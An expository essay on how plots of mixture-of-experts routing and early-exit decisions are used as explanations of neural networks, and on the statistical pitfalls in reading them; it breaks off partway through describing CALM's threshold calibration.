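# Plots of routing and early-exit decisions as explanations of neural networks, and how to judge them

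## What is being plotted, and why might it explain anything?

Conditional computation means running only some parts of a neural network and choosing those parts separately for each input, whereas an ordinary network does the same arithmetic for every input. Small switching components in the network make these choices, and anyone with access to the model can log them, recording for example that a word went to a particular sub-network or that an image patch stopped at the third layer. Researchers plot these records and often present the plots as explanations of what the model is doing.

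Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models and many vision models. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are small patches of an image or, in text, short words and pieces of longer ones. One version of the Llama language model needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*. For every token the model keeps a running list of numbers, which we can think of as the token's state. A layer is a repeated block of arithmetic that reads the state and adds to it. Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, also lets a token draw on the states of other tokens. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token.

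Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, works with models of 24 to 32 layers and points out that the standard procedure uses exactly as much computation on the word "the" in the middle of a stock phrase as on the final digit of a calculation. Conditional computation is an attempt to vary that amount from token to token.

### Three kinds of decision

A tutorial survey by Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), *Conditional computation in neural networks*, covers the whole family with one expression, $\Gamma(S, x_c) \subseteq S$. Here $S$ is a set of things the network could run, $x_c$ is the input that the choice depends on, and $\Gamma$ is a trainable operation that returns the subset to use. The kinds of network differ in what $S$ contains:

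- Width: $S$ holds parallel sub-networks within a layer, known as experts, and a token passes through a few of them.
- Depth: $S$ holds the layers themselves. In the early-exit version, the prediction comes from an intermediate layer and the layers after it never run.
- Input: $S$ holds the tokens, and later layers process only some of them.

*A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (Montello, Güldenring and colleagues, 2025) divides the computer-vision literature in the same way and counts 65 papers on early exits, 51 on dynamic routing and 31 on token selection.

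Token selection is the simplest of these to write down. It multiplies a matrix $X$, whose rows are the tokens, by a second matrix $M$, giving $X' = MX$. If every row of $M$ contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the product keeps some tokens and drops the rest. If a row has several 1s, it merges the corresponding tokens into one. The entries of $M$ depend on the image, and a small added module usually computes them. Scardapane and colleagues give the example of a photograph with a wide blue background, where most of the background patches could be dropped without harming the answer.

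### The expert layer, step by step

A mixture-of-experts layer has several experts where an ordinary layer would have one block. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) describes layers with up to thousands of experts, only a handful of which run for any given input. The aim was to increase a model's capacity by giving it far more parameters without using all of them on every token.

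For a token with state $x$, the layer works like this:

1. The router computes one score per expert, $h_i = x \cdot w_i$, where $w_i$ is a vector that training has fitted for expert $i$. These scores are the router logits. (Shazeer and colleagues also add random noise to them.)
2. The router keeps the $k$ highest scores and discards the others.
3. The softmax function turns the surviving scores into positive routing weights that add up to 1: $g_i = e^{h_i} / \sum_j e^{h_j}$, with the sum running over the selected experts.
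4. The selected experts run. The layer multiplies each expert's output $E_i(x)$ by its routing weight and adds up the results: $y = \sum_i g_i E_i(x)$.

Suppose there are four experts and $k = 2$, and the router gives one token the scores in the table.

| Expert | Router logit | Softmax over all four | Routing weight after top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.11 | – |
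| C | 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.05 | – |

Only experts C and A run. To keep the example small, suppose each expert returns a list of just two numbers, (2, −1) for C and (0, 3) for A. The layer's output is then 0.69 × (2, −1) + 0.31 × (0, 3) = (1.38, 0.24).

The third column is there because implementations differ in when they apply softmax. Shazeer and colleagues select the top $k$ scores first, while other designs apply softmax to all the scores and then select. Both pick the same experts because softmax preserves the ranking, but the weights differ (0.58 and 0.26 in the second design) unless the layer rescales the selected weights to sum to 1. Plots of routing weights from different models are therefore not directly comparable until someone has checked the order of operations.

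A log of this event might record only that A and C were chosen, or it might also include their weights. Neither version would show how close B came to being chosen. If A's score had fallen just below 0.3, B would have run instead, and the layer's output could have jumped. Shazeer and colleagues call these jumps "theoretically scary discontinuities" but say that they had not seen them cause trouble in practice. The weights are also an unreliable measure of how much each expert contributes. C has more than twice the weight of A here, yet the second number in the output is positive only because of A, whose raw output was large.

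### Why training has to spread the tokens out

Without intervention, the router tends to use only a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues found that it kept giving large weights to the same experts, and that the imbalance reinforced itself because those experts got more training, became better, and so received still more tokens. Scardapane and colleagues call the result expert starvation.

The usual remedy is load balancing, which adds a penalty during training. Shazeer and colleagues add up each expert's routing weights over a batch of examples and call the total its importance. The penalty is the squared coefficient of variation of these totals (their variance divided by their squared mean), times a constant set by hand. If four experts have importances of 25 each, the penalty is zero. If they have 70, 10, 10 and 10, it is about 1.08 times the constant. A second penalty evens out the number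 of examples per expert, because two experts can have equal importance when one receives a few examples with large weights and the other receives many with small weights, which overloads some of the hardware.

A chart of expert usage frequency shows the share of routing slots that went to each expert. If the chart is flat, that is partly a result of the training penalty. The penalty applies to totals over a batch, so an expert can still take all the tokens of one sort, provided the totals come out roughly even. But a token may also have gone to an expert because the router had to even out batches during training. Scardapane and colleagues mention that a method that assigned experts at random did surprisingly well, which casts doubt on the assumption that a working router must have learned a sensible division of labour.

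### The early-exit rule and the logit lens

Early exit needs a way to get a prediction from the middle of the network and a test for whether to trust it. *SpecBound* (2026) writes the basic rule as a formula, in which the model stops at the first layer $\ell$ where $p^{(\ell)} \geq \tau$. Here $p^{(\ell)}$ is the probability of the model's top candidate at layer $\ell$, and $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the engineer picks in advance. If the top candidate has probability 0.41 at layer 8, 0.72 at layer 16 and 0.93 at layer 24, a threshold of 0.9 gives exit layer 24 and a threshold of 0.7 gives exit layer 16. Image classifiers often use entropy instead, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and stop once it is at or below a set value.

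The exit layer therefore depends on both the token and the exit rule. Kaplan ran a 28-layer model with a single possible exit at layer 14. On arithmetic word problems, about 50 percent of tokens left early with a threshold of 0.98, and about 96 percent did with a threshold of 0.30. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) plots the distributions of exit depths for two models that run the same layers repeatedly, and these also shift with the threshold. The number of exit points is an engineering choice too. In Kaplan's smaller model, each confidence test takes about as much compute as five ordinary layers, so a second exit point rarely saves more compute than it uses.

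Some systems drop the confidence test. *TIDE* (2026) trains a small router to detect when a token's state has become nearly parallel to its state at the final layer. "Exited at layer 16" then means that the state had stopped changing much, not that the model was confident. Confidence can also mislead, because shallow layers can assign very high probability to a wrong token. *SpecBound* flattens the probabilities in those layers for this reason.

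All of this presupposes that a half-processed state already contains something like a prediction. The standard tool for looking is the logit lens, which passes an intermediate state through the model's own output layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give the algebra. Each layer adds an update to the state, so the final scores depend on the state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ plus all the updates still to come. The lens sets those later updates to zero:

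$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling step and $W_U$ is the output matrix. When a system exits early, it in effect acts on this kind of reading. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, *France* ranks first and *Paris* third when the state at the word "Tower" is read at layer 20.

The lens works better on some models than on others. In two of the models that Belrose and colleagues examined, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. In a third, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others, by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family differ by 0.0068 bits. Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a trained correction at each layer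 before the output matrix, and Kaplan's exit uses the same type of component. The early answer in an exit plot may therefore come partly from a component that was fitted after the model was trained.

The lens also has a limit that no correction removes. As Lincroft and colleagues explain, it shows what information is present in a state, but not whether the model uses it. Later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token, and the information they use may never appear near the top. Finding out what the model uses requires an intervention. Lincroft and colleagues copy the layer-20 state from the Eiffel Tower prompt into a matching prompt about the Colosseum, and the prediction changes from *Rome* to *Paris*.

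### The claim, and its attraction

In section 4.3 of their survey, Scardapane and colleagues assert that analysing and plotting routing decisions will "almost always provide valuable insights into the predictions". They name four kinds of plot:

- representative tokens that the router sent to each expert;
- the distribution of exit layers over a sequence that a language model generates;
- the tokens that a token-selecting network never discarded;
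- the number of experts that ran for each token.

Shortly afterwards the survey acknowledges that the field lacks principled benchmarks for analysing such plots, as does explainability generally. Without an agreed way to tell a good reading from a bad one, "almost always" is an impression. The section cites published examples of the plots but reports no test of how well any of them explains a prediction. The survey's previous section is more cautious, listing as an open problem how far the specialisation of experts matches categories that people would recognise.

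Still, the claim is appealing, and a comparison with saliency maps shows why. A saliency map is a heat map over the input, computed separately from the prediction, that estimates how much each pixel or word mattered. Lincroft and colleagues, summarising earlier studies, report that saliency maps often look much the same whether or not the model has learned anything, and that users assume highlighted regions caused the prediction even when the model does not rely on them.

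A routing record avoids the estimation step. Expert B did not run for the token in the example above, and no choice of method or colour scale changes that. The record is also discrete, since an expert either ran or did not, so the reader doesn't have to judge where "important" begins, as they would with a heat map. Logging the choice takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute it anyway.

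The record doesn't show why the router made a choice or what difference that choice made. The router compared a list of perhaps a thousand or more numbers with a few learned vectors, and the log records only which experts scored highest. If the token was "court", those numbers also encoded its position, neighbours and grammatical role, and the log doesn't show which of these decided the result. A reader who sees "court", "judge" and "plaintiff" under one expert will label it "legal language", but the log doesn't show that the tokens were sent there for their legal meaning.

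On the second point, a choice can be real and make no difference, since another expert might have returned nearly the same output. It can also make a difference that the plot doesn't show. Kaplan's 28-layer model could release the most tokens early when the text was arithmetic, and the full model gave high probability to 90 percent of those early answers. An exit plot would look reassuring. But three models that each solved sixty arithmetic problems when run in full solved only 10 to 28 of them with early exit, even though most of the early tokens were acceptable individually.

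Expert B can influence a token even if it did not run on that token. It may have processed an earlier token, and attention may have carried the result forward.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other, and they consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

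Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking explanations more, so they make better decisions, even though every highlight is arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg use the case to warn that better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness. They also exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality from tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. By this standard, if everyone finds the group of tokens under an expert meaningful, that is evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

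A routing plot records what ran in the model, which is different from explaining the model's answer. "Expert 12 processed these forty tokens" is a record, and it is true if the logging code works. "Expert 12 handles legal language, and that is why the model answered as it did" is an explanation, and it can be unfaithful even if every point on the plot is correct. The plot's accuracy makes the explanation seem more credible than the evidence warrants. Attention weights are a precedent. The model computes and uses them, and some researchers treated them as inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating inherent interpretability as a claim until someone has tested it by the same standards as any post-hoc explanation.

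They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs than demand perfection, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. The claim "this expert handles punctuation" might hold in one layer and fail in the next, and a few exceptional tokens would not be enough to refute it.

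## Which plots of expert routing are used, and what were they taken to show?

A claim like "this expert handles punctuation" usually starts from a routing log with one line for every token at every layer. Such logs run to millions of lines, so researchers summarize them as counts divided by some denominator. The choice of denominator can determine what the plot appears to show.

### One set of counts, two pictures

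Suppose a model reads 1,000 tokens of code and 9,000 tokens of prose, and one expert receives 500 of the code tokens and 1,000 of the prose tokens.

| | Code | Prose | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the corpus | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens sent to the expert | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of the domain that the expert received | 50% | 11% | 15% |
| Share of the expert's own input | 33% | 67% | 100% |

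This expert looks like a code expert when its token counts are divided by the size of each domain, because it received half of all the code tokens, but it looks like a prose expert when they are divided by the expert's own total, because two-thirds of its input is prose. Both figures are correct, but the first kind measures the chance that the expert runs given a code token, while the second measures the chance that a token was code given that the expert ran.

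The share of code in the expert's input also depends on the mix of code and prose chosen for the corpus. Suppose the corpus had contained 5,000 tokens of each, and the same router had sent them to the expert at the same rates. The expert would have received 2,500 code tokens and about 556 prose tokens, so its input would have been 82% code with no change to the model.

Dividing by code's share of the corpus removes this effect. Code makes up 33% of the expert's input but 10% of the corpus, so it is over-represented 3.3 times. The other row gives the same ratio (50% divided by 15%). The ratio is 1 when routing ignores the domain, which is a useful null baseline, but it doesn't show how many tokens the expert received. An expert that received only 5 code tokens and 10 prose tokens from this corpus would also score 3.3.

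The table below lists the common plots for a layer with $E$ experts, of which $k$ run for each token. The last column applies to a layer that uses its experts evenly.

| Plot | What it counts | What it divides by | A flat result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text coloured by expert | Each token's top expert | Nothing | Neighbours match in $1/E$ of cases |
| Token list, by count | Times the expert received a token | Nothing | The corpus's commonest tokens, for every expert |
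| Token list, by share | Times the expert received a token | All occurrences of that token | $k/E$ |
| Domain chart | Tokens of a domain sent to the expert | All tokens of that domain | $k/E$ |
| Co-activation matrix | Tokens on which both experts ran | Tokens on which one of them ran | $(k-1)/(E-1)$ |
| Router entropy | Spread of the router's probabilities | Sometimes $\log E$ | $\log E$, or 1 after division |
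| Router confidence | The highest probability for each token | Number of tokens | $1/E$ |
| Cosine similarity | Match between the usage frequencies of two texts | Lengths of the two frequency vectors | 1 for every pair |
| Jaccard overlap | Experts among the most used in both texts | Experts among the most used in either | High for every pair |

### Text coloured by expert

The simplest plot prints a passage and colours each token's background by its top expert. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) shows such plots of Python code, mathematics and English for a language model that has 8 experts per layer and runs 2 of them for each token. Words such as "self" in Python and "Question" in English span several tokens, but these often go through the same expert. Indentation in code always goes to the same experts, most clearly in the first and last layers. The paper takes this to show that the choice of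 expert depends more on syntax than on subject.

Runs of one colour are easy to notice in such a picture, but some would appear by chance. If each token's top expert were chosen at random from 8, consecutive tokens would share a top expert 12.5% of the time. Across eight kinds of text, *Mixtral of Experts* reports rates of 14% to 15% in the first layer, which is close to chance, 24% to 28% in a middle layer, about twice chance, and 20% to 26% in the last layer.

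The paper also counts a match when neighbouring tokens share at least one of their two experts. The rate expected by chance is then much higher, at $1 - \frac{6}{8}\cdot\frac{5}{7} \approx 46\%$, and the rates in the middle layer are 62% to 67%. A reader who saw the 67% without the 46% would greatly overestimate how far routing departs from chance. In the last layer, the rate for synthetic mathematics problems is 44.5%, slightly below chance.

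These baselines assume that the layer uses all its experts equally. If two of the eight took a quarter of the tokens each and the other six split the rest evenly, random assignment would produce matches 16.7% of the time instead of 12.5%. Mixtral's usage is nearly even, so the correction there is small, but it would be larger for a model with uneven usage. *Mixtral of Experts* concludes from the repeats that an expert is worth keeping in fast memory after it runs, to save time. That conclusion holds whatever the reason for the repeats.

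### Lists of tokens and image patches

Another display lists tokens that each expert received. *ST-MoE* (2022) contains well-known examples, from a model with an encoder that reads text with gaps and a decoder that fills the gaps. The researchers ran a batch of text through the model and inspected the assignments by hand. In the encoder, they found experts for punctuation, verbs, proper names, numbers and visual descriptions, and in every layer at least one expert that specialised in the gap markers. They found no meaningful specialisation in the decoder.

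The labels fit their lists only loosely. The "visual descriptions" list includes "dark", "blue" and "yellow", but also "know" and "mama". *ST-MoE* also states that the lists were chosen from among many others that had no clear theme. The lists are good evidence that some experts have a recognisable speciality, but they don't show how common such experts are.

*Self-Routing* (2026) avoids the picking by applying one rule to every expert. It takes about 4.5 million token positions of web text, assigns each to its top expert, and lists the 20 tokens each expert received most often. From the middle layers onward, stable patterns appear around punctuation, function words and numbers. But punctuation and function words are also the most common tokens in English and would top every list of raw counts even if the router assigned tokens at random, so the evidence has to come from differences between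 the lists.

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, divide by the frequency of the token instead. Their model has 64 experts per layer and runs 8 for each token. For expert $E_i$ and vocabulary item $x$, they define

$$\text{vocabulary specialisation}(E_i, x) = \frac{N_{x,E_i}}{N_x},$$

where $N_x$ is the number of times $x$ occurs and $N_{x,E_i}$ is the number of those occurrences that went to the expert. If they count only each token's top expert, a flat result is 1/64, or 1.6%. Many of the values they report for layer 7 are above 80%. One expert there has "Jesus", "God" and "Quran" near the top of its list, another has weekdays and sports, and a third has "Iraq", "Lebanon" and "Egypt".

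This division favours rare tokens as strongly as raw counts favour common ones, because a token that appears only a few times can easily reach 100%. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore leave out tokens that appear fewer than 10 times, though 10 appearances could still come from one or two web pages. Labelling the experts is also a matter of judgement. They describe one expert as specialising in measurements, based on tokens such as "sq", "YR" and "GHz", but the same list contains "reversal" and "tomb".

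The item $x$ can also be the token that the model is about to predict, rather than the one it has just read. Muennighoff and colleagues repeat the calculation this way and find that specialisation in later layers follows the predicted token more than the input token. A list of input tokens for a late layer may therefore look like noise because it sorts by input rather than by prediction. Token lists do poorly as explanations in at least one direct comparison, in which *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives them a score of 0.30, against 0.49 for explanations built from features of the model's internal state.

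The same display works for vision, with image patches in place of words. *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (2022) studies a network that processes both pictures and captions through one set of experts. Some experts received only image patches, some only text, and some both. Among the image experts, some received patches with particular colours or lines, and others received faces or lettering. The researchers interpreted this as semantically meaningful experts emerging, and stressed that they had not assigned any expert a specialty.

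### Domain charts and their disagreements

A domain chart tests whether experts divide the work by subject. It shows how much of the text from each of several sources went to each expert. *Mixtral of Experts* plots this for parts of the Pile, a public collection of varied text, and describes the lack of obvious patterns by topic as surprising. Physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers had very similar distributions across experts at every layer examined. Only the synthetic mathematics problems had a different distribution, and the difference was marginal.

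OLMoE produced a different picture. Muennighoff and colleagues define domain specialisation as

$$\text{domain specialisation}(E_i, D) = \frac{N_{E_i,D}}{N_D},$$

the fraction of the tokens of domain $D$ for which expert $E_i$ was among those selected. They found many experts well above or below the flat line. One expert in the first layer received nearly all tokens from scientific papers, and in layer 7 scientific papers and computer code often used the same experts. For C4, a general web crawl, usage was much more even. They then drew the chart for Mixtral as well, and it came out as flat as before.

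*Mixtral of Experts* and *OLMoE* both chart Mixtral's routing, but the line for "no specialisation" is at 12.5% in the first and 25% in the second. The two lines mean the same thing. Each token fills two routing slots, and *Mixtral of Experts* divides by slots while *OLMoE* divides by tokens. The line for the OLMoE model itself is also at 12.5%, because 8 of its 64 experts run for each token, so a reader can easily be misled by comparing bar heights across the papers.

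Mixtral and OLMoE therefore do differ, and there are several possible causes. Mixtral has 8 experts per layer and OLMoE has 64, so each of Mixtral's experts has to handle a wider range of text. This can't be the whole explanation, because *ReMoE* (2024) compares two small models with 8 experts each and finds a difference between them. The standard model's charts were nearly flat. The other model used a routing rule that lets the number of active experts vary, and it sent more than half the tokens from scientific papers, code and a programming forum to a single expert in a middle layer.

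Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that Mixtral's experts had limited room to diverge because they all began as copies of an existing ordinary model, Mistral. This is a reasonable guess, but that history is in doubt because *MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025) describes Mixtral as trained from scratch.

Load balancing is another possible explanation, and its effect seems to depend heavily on the size of the group over which training balances the experts. A second, multilingual model in *ST-MoE* has experts for numbers and for prepositions in several languages at once ("for" alongside French "pour") but none devoted to a single language. The paper points out that training balanced the experts within groups of usually two to four text sequences. Such a group contains at most a few languages, so the balancing penalty pushes every expert to process some of every language. Wang,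 Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, cite a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues in which balancing over small batches left a model with the same expert usage for every topic. A flat chart can therefore result from how the training data was batched.

According to Wang and colleagues, the technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from China, found, like OLMoE, that texts from different domains activated markedly different experts. They add that developers who publish such charts mostly want to catch experts that are becoming copies of one another, which wastes the model's capacity. Muennighoff and colleagues took their own chart as a sign of little redundancy between experts. But the chart shows only which experts the tokens went to, not what the experts did with them.

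### Experts that run together

A co-activation matrix has a row and a column for every expert in a layer. Each cell gives $N_{ij}/N_i$, the fraction of expert $i$'s tokens that expert $j$ also processed, where $N_{ij}$ counts the tokens that both processed. The matrix isn't symmetric. If expert A processed 1,000 tokens, B processed 100, and both processed 90 of the same tokens, then B processed 9% of A's tokens and A processed 90% of B's.

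Muennighoff and colleagues found little strong co-activation in OLMoE, apart from a few groups of two or three experts. One pair, with a co-activation of 60%, processes connecting words such as "Then" and "Therefore". They suggest that developers could merge experts that nearly always run together, or place them on the same device to reduce communication between devices. They take the general absence of such pairs as another hint that the experts are not redundant.

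The average value in a co-activation matrix is fixed by how many experts the model has and how many run at once. When one of OLMoE's experts runs, exactly seven of the other 63 also run, so the values in each row always add up to 7 and average 7/63, or 11%. Only the differences between values within a row carry information. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) does not seem to account for this. It reports a co-activation of about 0.0002 for all its models, which run 4 of 256 experts, and concludes that the router selects experts largely independently. But any router that runs 4 of 256 experts activates 6 of the 32,640 possible pairs each time, so the average frequency of a pair is always 6/32,640, or 0.00018. If 0.0002 is an average over pairs, as it appears to be, it can't show whether experts are selected independently.

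### Entropy and confidence

Some plots show how concentrated the router's probabilities are rather than which experts it selects. The usual measure is the entropy of those probabilities, $H = -\sum_e g_e \log g_e$. As Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) note in *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts*, entropy is zero when one expert has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log E$, when all $E$ experts have equal probability. A simpler measure, router confidence, is each token's highest expert probability, averaged over tokens.

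For the earlier token, the router gave four experts probabilities of 0.26, 0.11, 0.58 and 0.05. Its confidence is 0.58, compared with 0.25 if all four probabilities were equal, and its entropy is about 1.05, or 76% of the maximum. Computing entropy from only the weights of the two selected experts (0.31 and 0.69) gives 0.62, or 45% of the same maximum. The router's original probabilities are the same in both cases, so a plot of entropy needs to state which probabilities were used.

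It also matters whether the averaging comes before or after the entropy. *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* uses both orders:

$$H_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(p(\cdot \mid x_i)\big), \qquad H_{\text{average}} = H\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(\cdot \mid x_i)\Big).$$

If a router sends each of four tokens to a different one of four experts with probability 1, the per-token entropy is 0 and the entropy of the average is $\log 4$. If it instead gives all four experts equal probability for every token, both values are $\log 4$. High entropy of the average is therefore consistent with both confident and uniform routing of individual tokens.

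In LIMoE, the training penalties partly determine what the routing plots show. The training data had 3 to 17 times more image tokens than text tokens. With the usual load-balancing penalty, the router could come within 0.5% of the ideal score by spreading the image tokens perfectly and dropping all the text, and a chart of overall expert usage would still have looked balanced. The researchers therefore added a penalty that makes each text token's routing decisive and another that spreads text over several experts, up to a threshold $\tau$. When they varied the threshold, the number of text experts was roughly $e^{\tau}$, so the number that appears in a plot of LIMoE is approximately one the researchers chose. The network did learn the split between text and image experts, since experts devoted to one kind of input also appeared without these penalties.

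*ST-MoE* uses entropy for another purpose, to support its token lists. It measures how widely the gap markers alone are spread over 32 experts. An even spread would give about 3.5. The encoder's layers range from 2.2, equivalent to even use of about nine experts, down to 1.2, equivalent to about three. Every decoder layer scores 3.4. This is stronger evidence than the lists because it covers all the markers and has a null baseline, the even spread, but it concerns only one unusual type of token that never occurs in ordinary text.

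Wang and colleagues tested whether the router's confidence could be used to detect unfamiliar input. When they shuffled or reversed the tokens of ordinary web text, the confidence fell. Low confidence may therefore mean that the text is unfamiliar to the model, rather than that a token lies between two experts' specialities.

The same name can refer to different measures. In *OLMoE*, "router saturation" is the share of expert choices at some point in training that match those of the finished model. It reached about 60% after the first 1% of pretraining, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* says it follows OLMoE's framework, but uses "router saturation" to mean per-token entropy.

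### Comparing the usage of two texts

To ask whether two texts use similar experts, researchers first turn each into a list of usage frequencies. For a text of $T$ tokens, expert $e$ has frequency $p_e = n_e/(Tk)$, where $n_e$ is the number of tokens it processed. Wang and colleagues compare two such lists, $p$ and $q$, with the cosine similarity

$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{\sum_e p_e q_e}{\sqrt{\sum_e p_e^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_e q_e^2}}.$$

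They also use Jaccard overlap. For each text they take the smallest set of most-used experts that together account for a share $P$ of its routing, often 80%. With $A$ and $B$ as the two sets, the overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Both measures tend to be high. If one text uses four experts at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and another uses them in the opposite order, their cosine similarity is still 0.67. With $P$ at 80%, each text needs three experts to cover that share of its routing, and two of them are in both sets, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.5. If a layer uses all its experts almost evenly, covering 80% of the routing takes about 80% of the experts. Two sets of that size must share at least 60% of the layer's experts, so the Jaccard overlap can't fall much below 0.6 whatever the texts are about. These values can be interpreted only by comparing them with the same measure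 for other pairs of texts.

Overlap measures helped to qualify one of the bolder claims about routing. *OpenMoE* (2024), which describes an early family of openly released models, reports that a given token in the vocabulary always goes to the same expert, whatever the context. The assignments settled very early and survived a change in the training data from 52% code to 20% and a change of training objective. The paper's explanation is that once an expert has adapted to a token, sending that token elsewhere raises the error, so training restores the original assignment. On this account, the router would amount to a lookup table, and a list of the tokens sent to each expert would describe it almost completely.

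Later work found this to be roughly right in the early layers and wrong in later ones. Wang and colleagues gave the open model gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a programming context. The experts selected in the two cases overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) tests whether different tokens that follow the same opening share experts. Their Jaccard overlap was about 0.09 in the first layer and 0.22 in a middle layer, 14 times the chance level.

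The two papers explain OpenMoE's result differently. Wang and colleagues think that its models had not trained for long enough, whereas *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* suggests that OpenMoE did not separate the layers. Neither paper retrained OpenMoE to test its explanation. In both papers' own measurements, the answer depends on depth.

### What averaging over layers removes

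The visualiser in MixtureKit, a software library from December 2025, shows what happens to depth in a convenient display. MixtureKit builds a mixture-of-experts model out of several existing models. In the main example, Chamma and colleagues combine a general model with one trained further on Egyptian Arabic in Arabic script and another trained on the same dialect in Latin letters. Two of the three experts run for each token. The user types a prompt, and for each token the tool averages an expert's routing weight over the $n$ places where the model made a choice:

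$$\text{average weight} = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}{n}.$$

A layer can have up to three routers, because three parts of its main block can each have a separate one. An expert that a router did not select counts as zero in the averages. One view shows these averages as percentages, and another colours each token by the expert with the largest average.

If a token uses only the Arabic-script expert in the first half of the network and only the Latin-script expert in the second half, its averages are 50% each. The reader can't tell it from a token that used both experts equally at every layer, and can't see the order in which the experts were used, which may be the interesting part. Colouring each token by its largest average also hides the margin. A token with averages of 34%, 33% and 33% gets the same solid colour as one with 98%, 1% and 1%, so the coloured view can't show a near-even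 split.

Chamma and colleagues also describe the colouring in two ways that can disagree. They say in their introduction that the colour represents the expert with the most votes across layers, but their formula uses the expert with the largest average weight. Suppose expert A has weight 0.55 and expert B has 0.45 in three layers, while A has 0.05 and B has 0.95 in two others. A wins the vote by three to two, but B has the larger average weight, 0.65 to 0.35.

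The tool lets users restrict the average to chosen layers and parts, which recovers much of the detail that the default display discards. Averaging across layers also has a justification in MixtureKit, because the Arabic-script expert in every layer comes from the same source model and the label therefore keeps its meaning across layers. This justification doesn't apply to a model trained from scratch as a mixture of experts, where the numbering is arbitrary and expert 5 in one layer has no special connection with expert 5 in the next.

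*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) computes an index from the relative difference between an expert's mean routing weight on Hebrew and on English, averages it over all layers, and calls an expert shared if the result is between −0.1 and +0.1. It counts 94 of the 128 experts (73%) in a Nemotron model as shared, against 44% in a Qwen model. But if "expert 5" has a higher weight on Hebrew in one layer and on English in another, the two values can cancel, and the chart then shows two specialised sub-networks as one shared expert. Some of Nemotron's apparent neutrality could come from this cancellation, and a separate count for each layer would show how much.

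## Does a plot of exit layers show which tokens are easy?

To plot exit layers, researchers either colour each word of a generated text by its exit layer or draw a histogram of how many tokens stopped at each layer.

Neither plot shows by itself that a token which stopped early was easy, because several things besides difficulty affect the exit layer. The usual reading, that it was easy, comes from the idea behind the method. Google Research's blog post *Accelerating text generation with Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (CALM)* (2022) starts from the intuition that some next-word predictions are easier than others and that some continuations of a sentence are trivial. But even if easy tokens do need fewer layers, it doesn't follow that a token which used few layers was easy.

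### CALM's three tests

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) describes the system in the blog post. The system uses T5, in which an encoder reads the input and an eight-layer decoder writes the output, and lets tokens leave the decoder early. The coloured example is a summary of a news article. Most of its tokens are green because they stopped after one or a few layers, and a handful are red because they used all eight. The summary appears twice, under a higher and a lower threshold. The two versions differ in wording as well as colour, since one different early word can change everything after it.

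Schuster and colleagues tried three ways of scoring confidence at a layer:

- Softmax response is the gap between the two highest word probabilities at that layer.
- State saturation is the cosine similarity between the token's state at that layer and its state one layer earlier.
- The trained classifier is a linear function of the state, fitted to predict whether the layer's top word matches the final layer's top word.

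These scores can lead to opposite decisions for the same token. If the two most likely words have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, the softmax response is only 0.05, and the token continues. But if the state has hardly changed since the previous layer, the saturation score might be 0.99, and a model using that score would stop the token there.

The threshold comes from a target for the whole text. The user chooses a tolerance $\delta$, the largest acceptable average distance between the early-exit text and the full model's text on a scale from 0 to 1, and a permitted probability of failure $\epsilon$, which Schuster and colleagues set at 0.05. Calibration then works down a list of thresholds:

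1. Start with the strictest threshold, generate text for $n$ sample prompts, and compute the average distance $\hat{E}$ from the full model's text.
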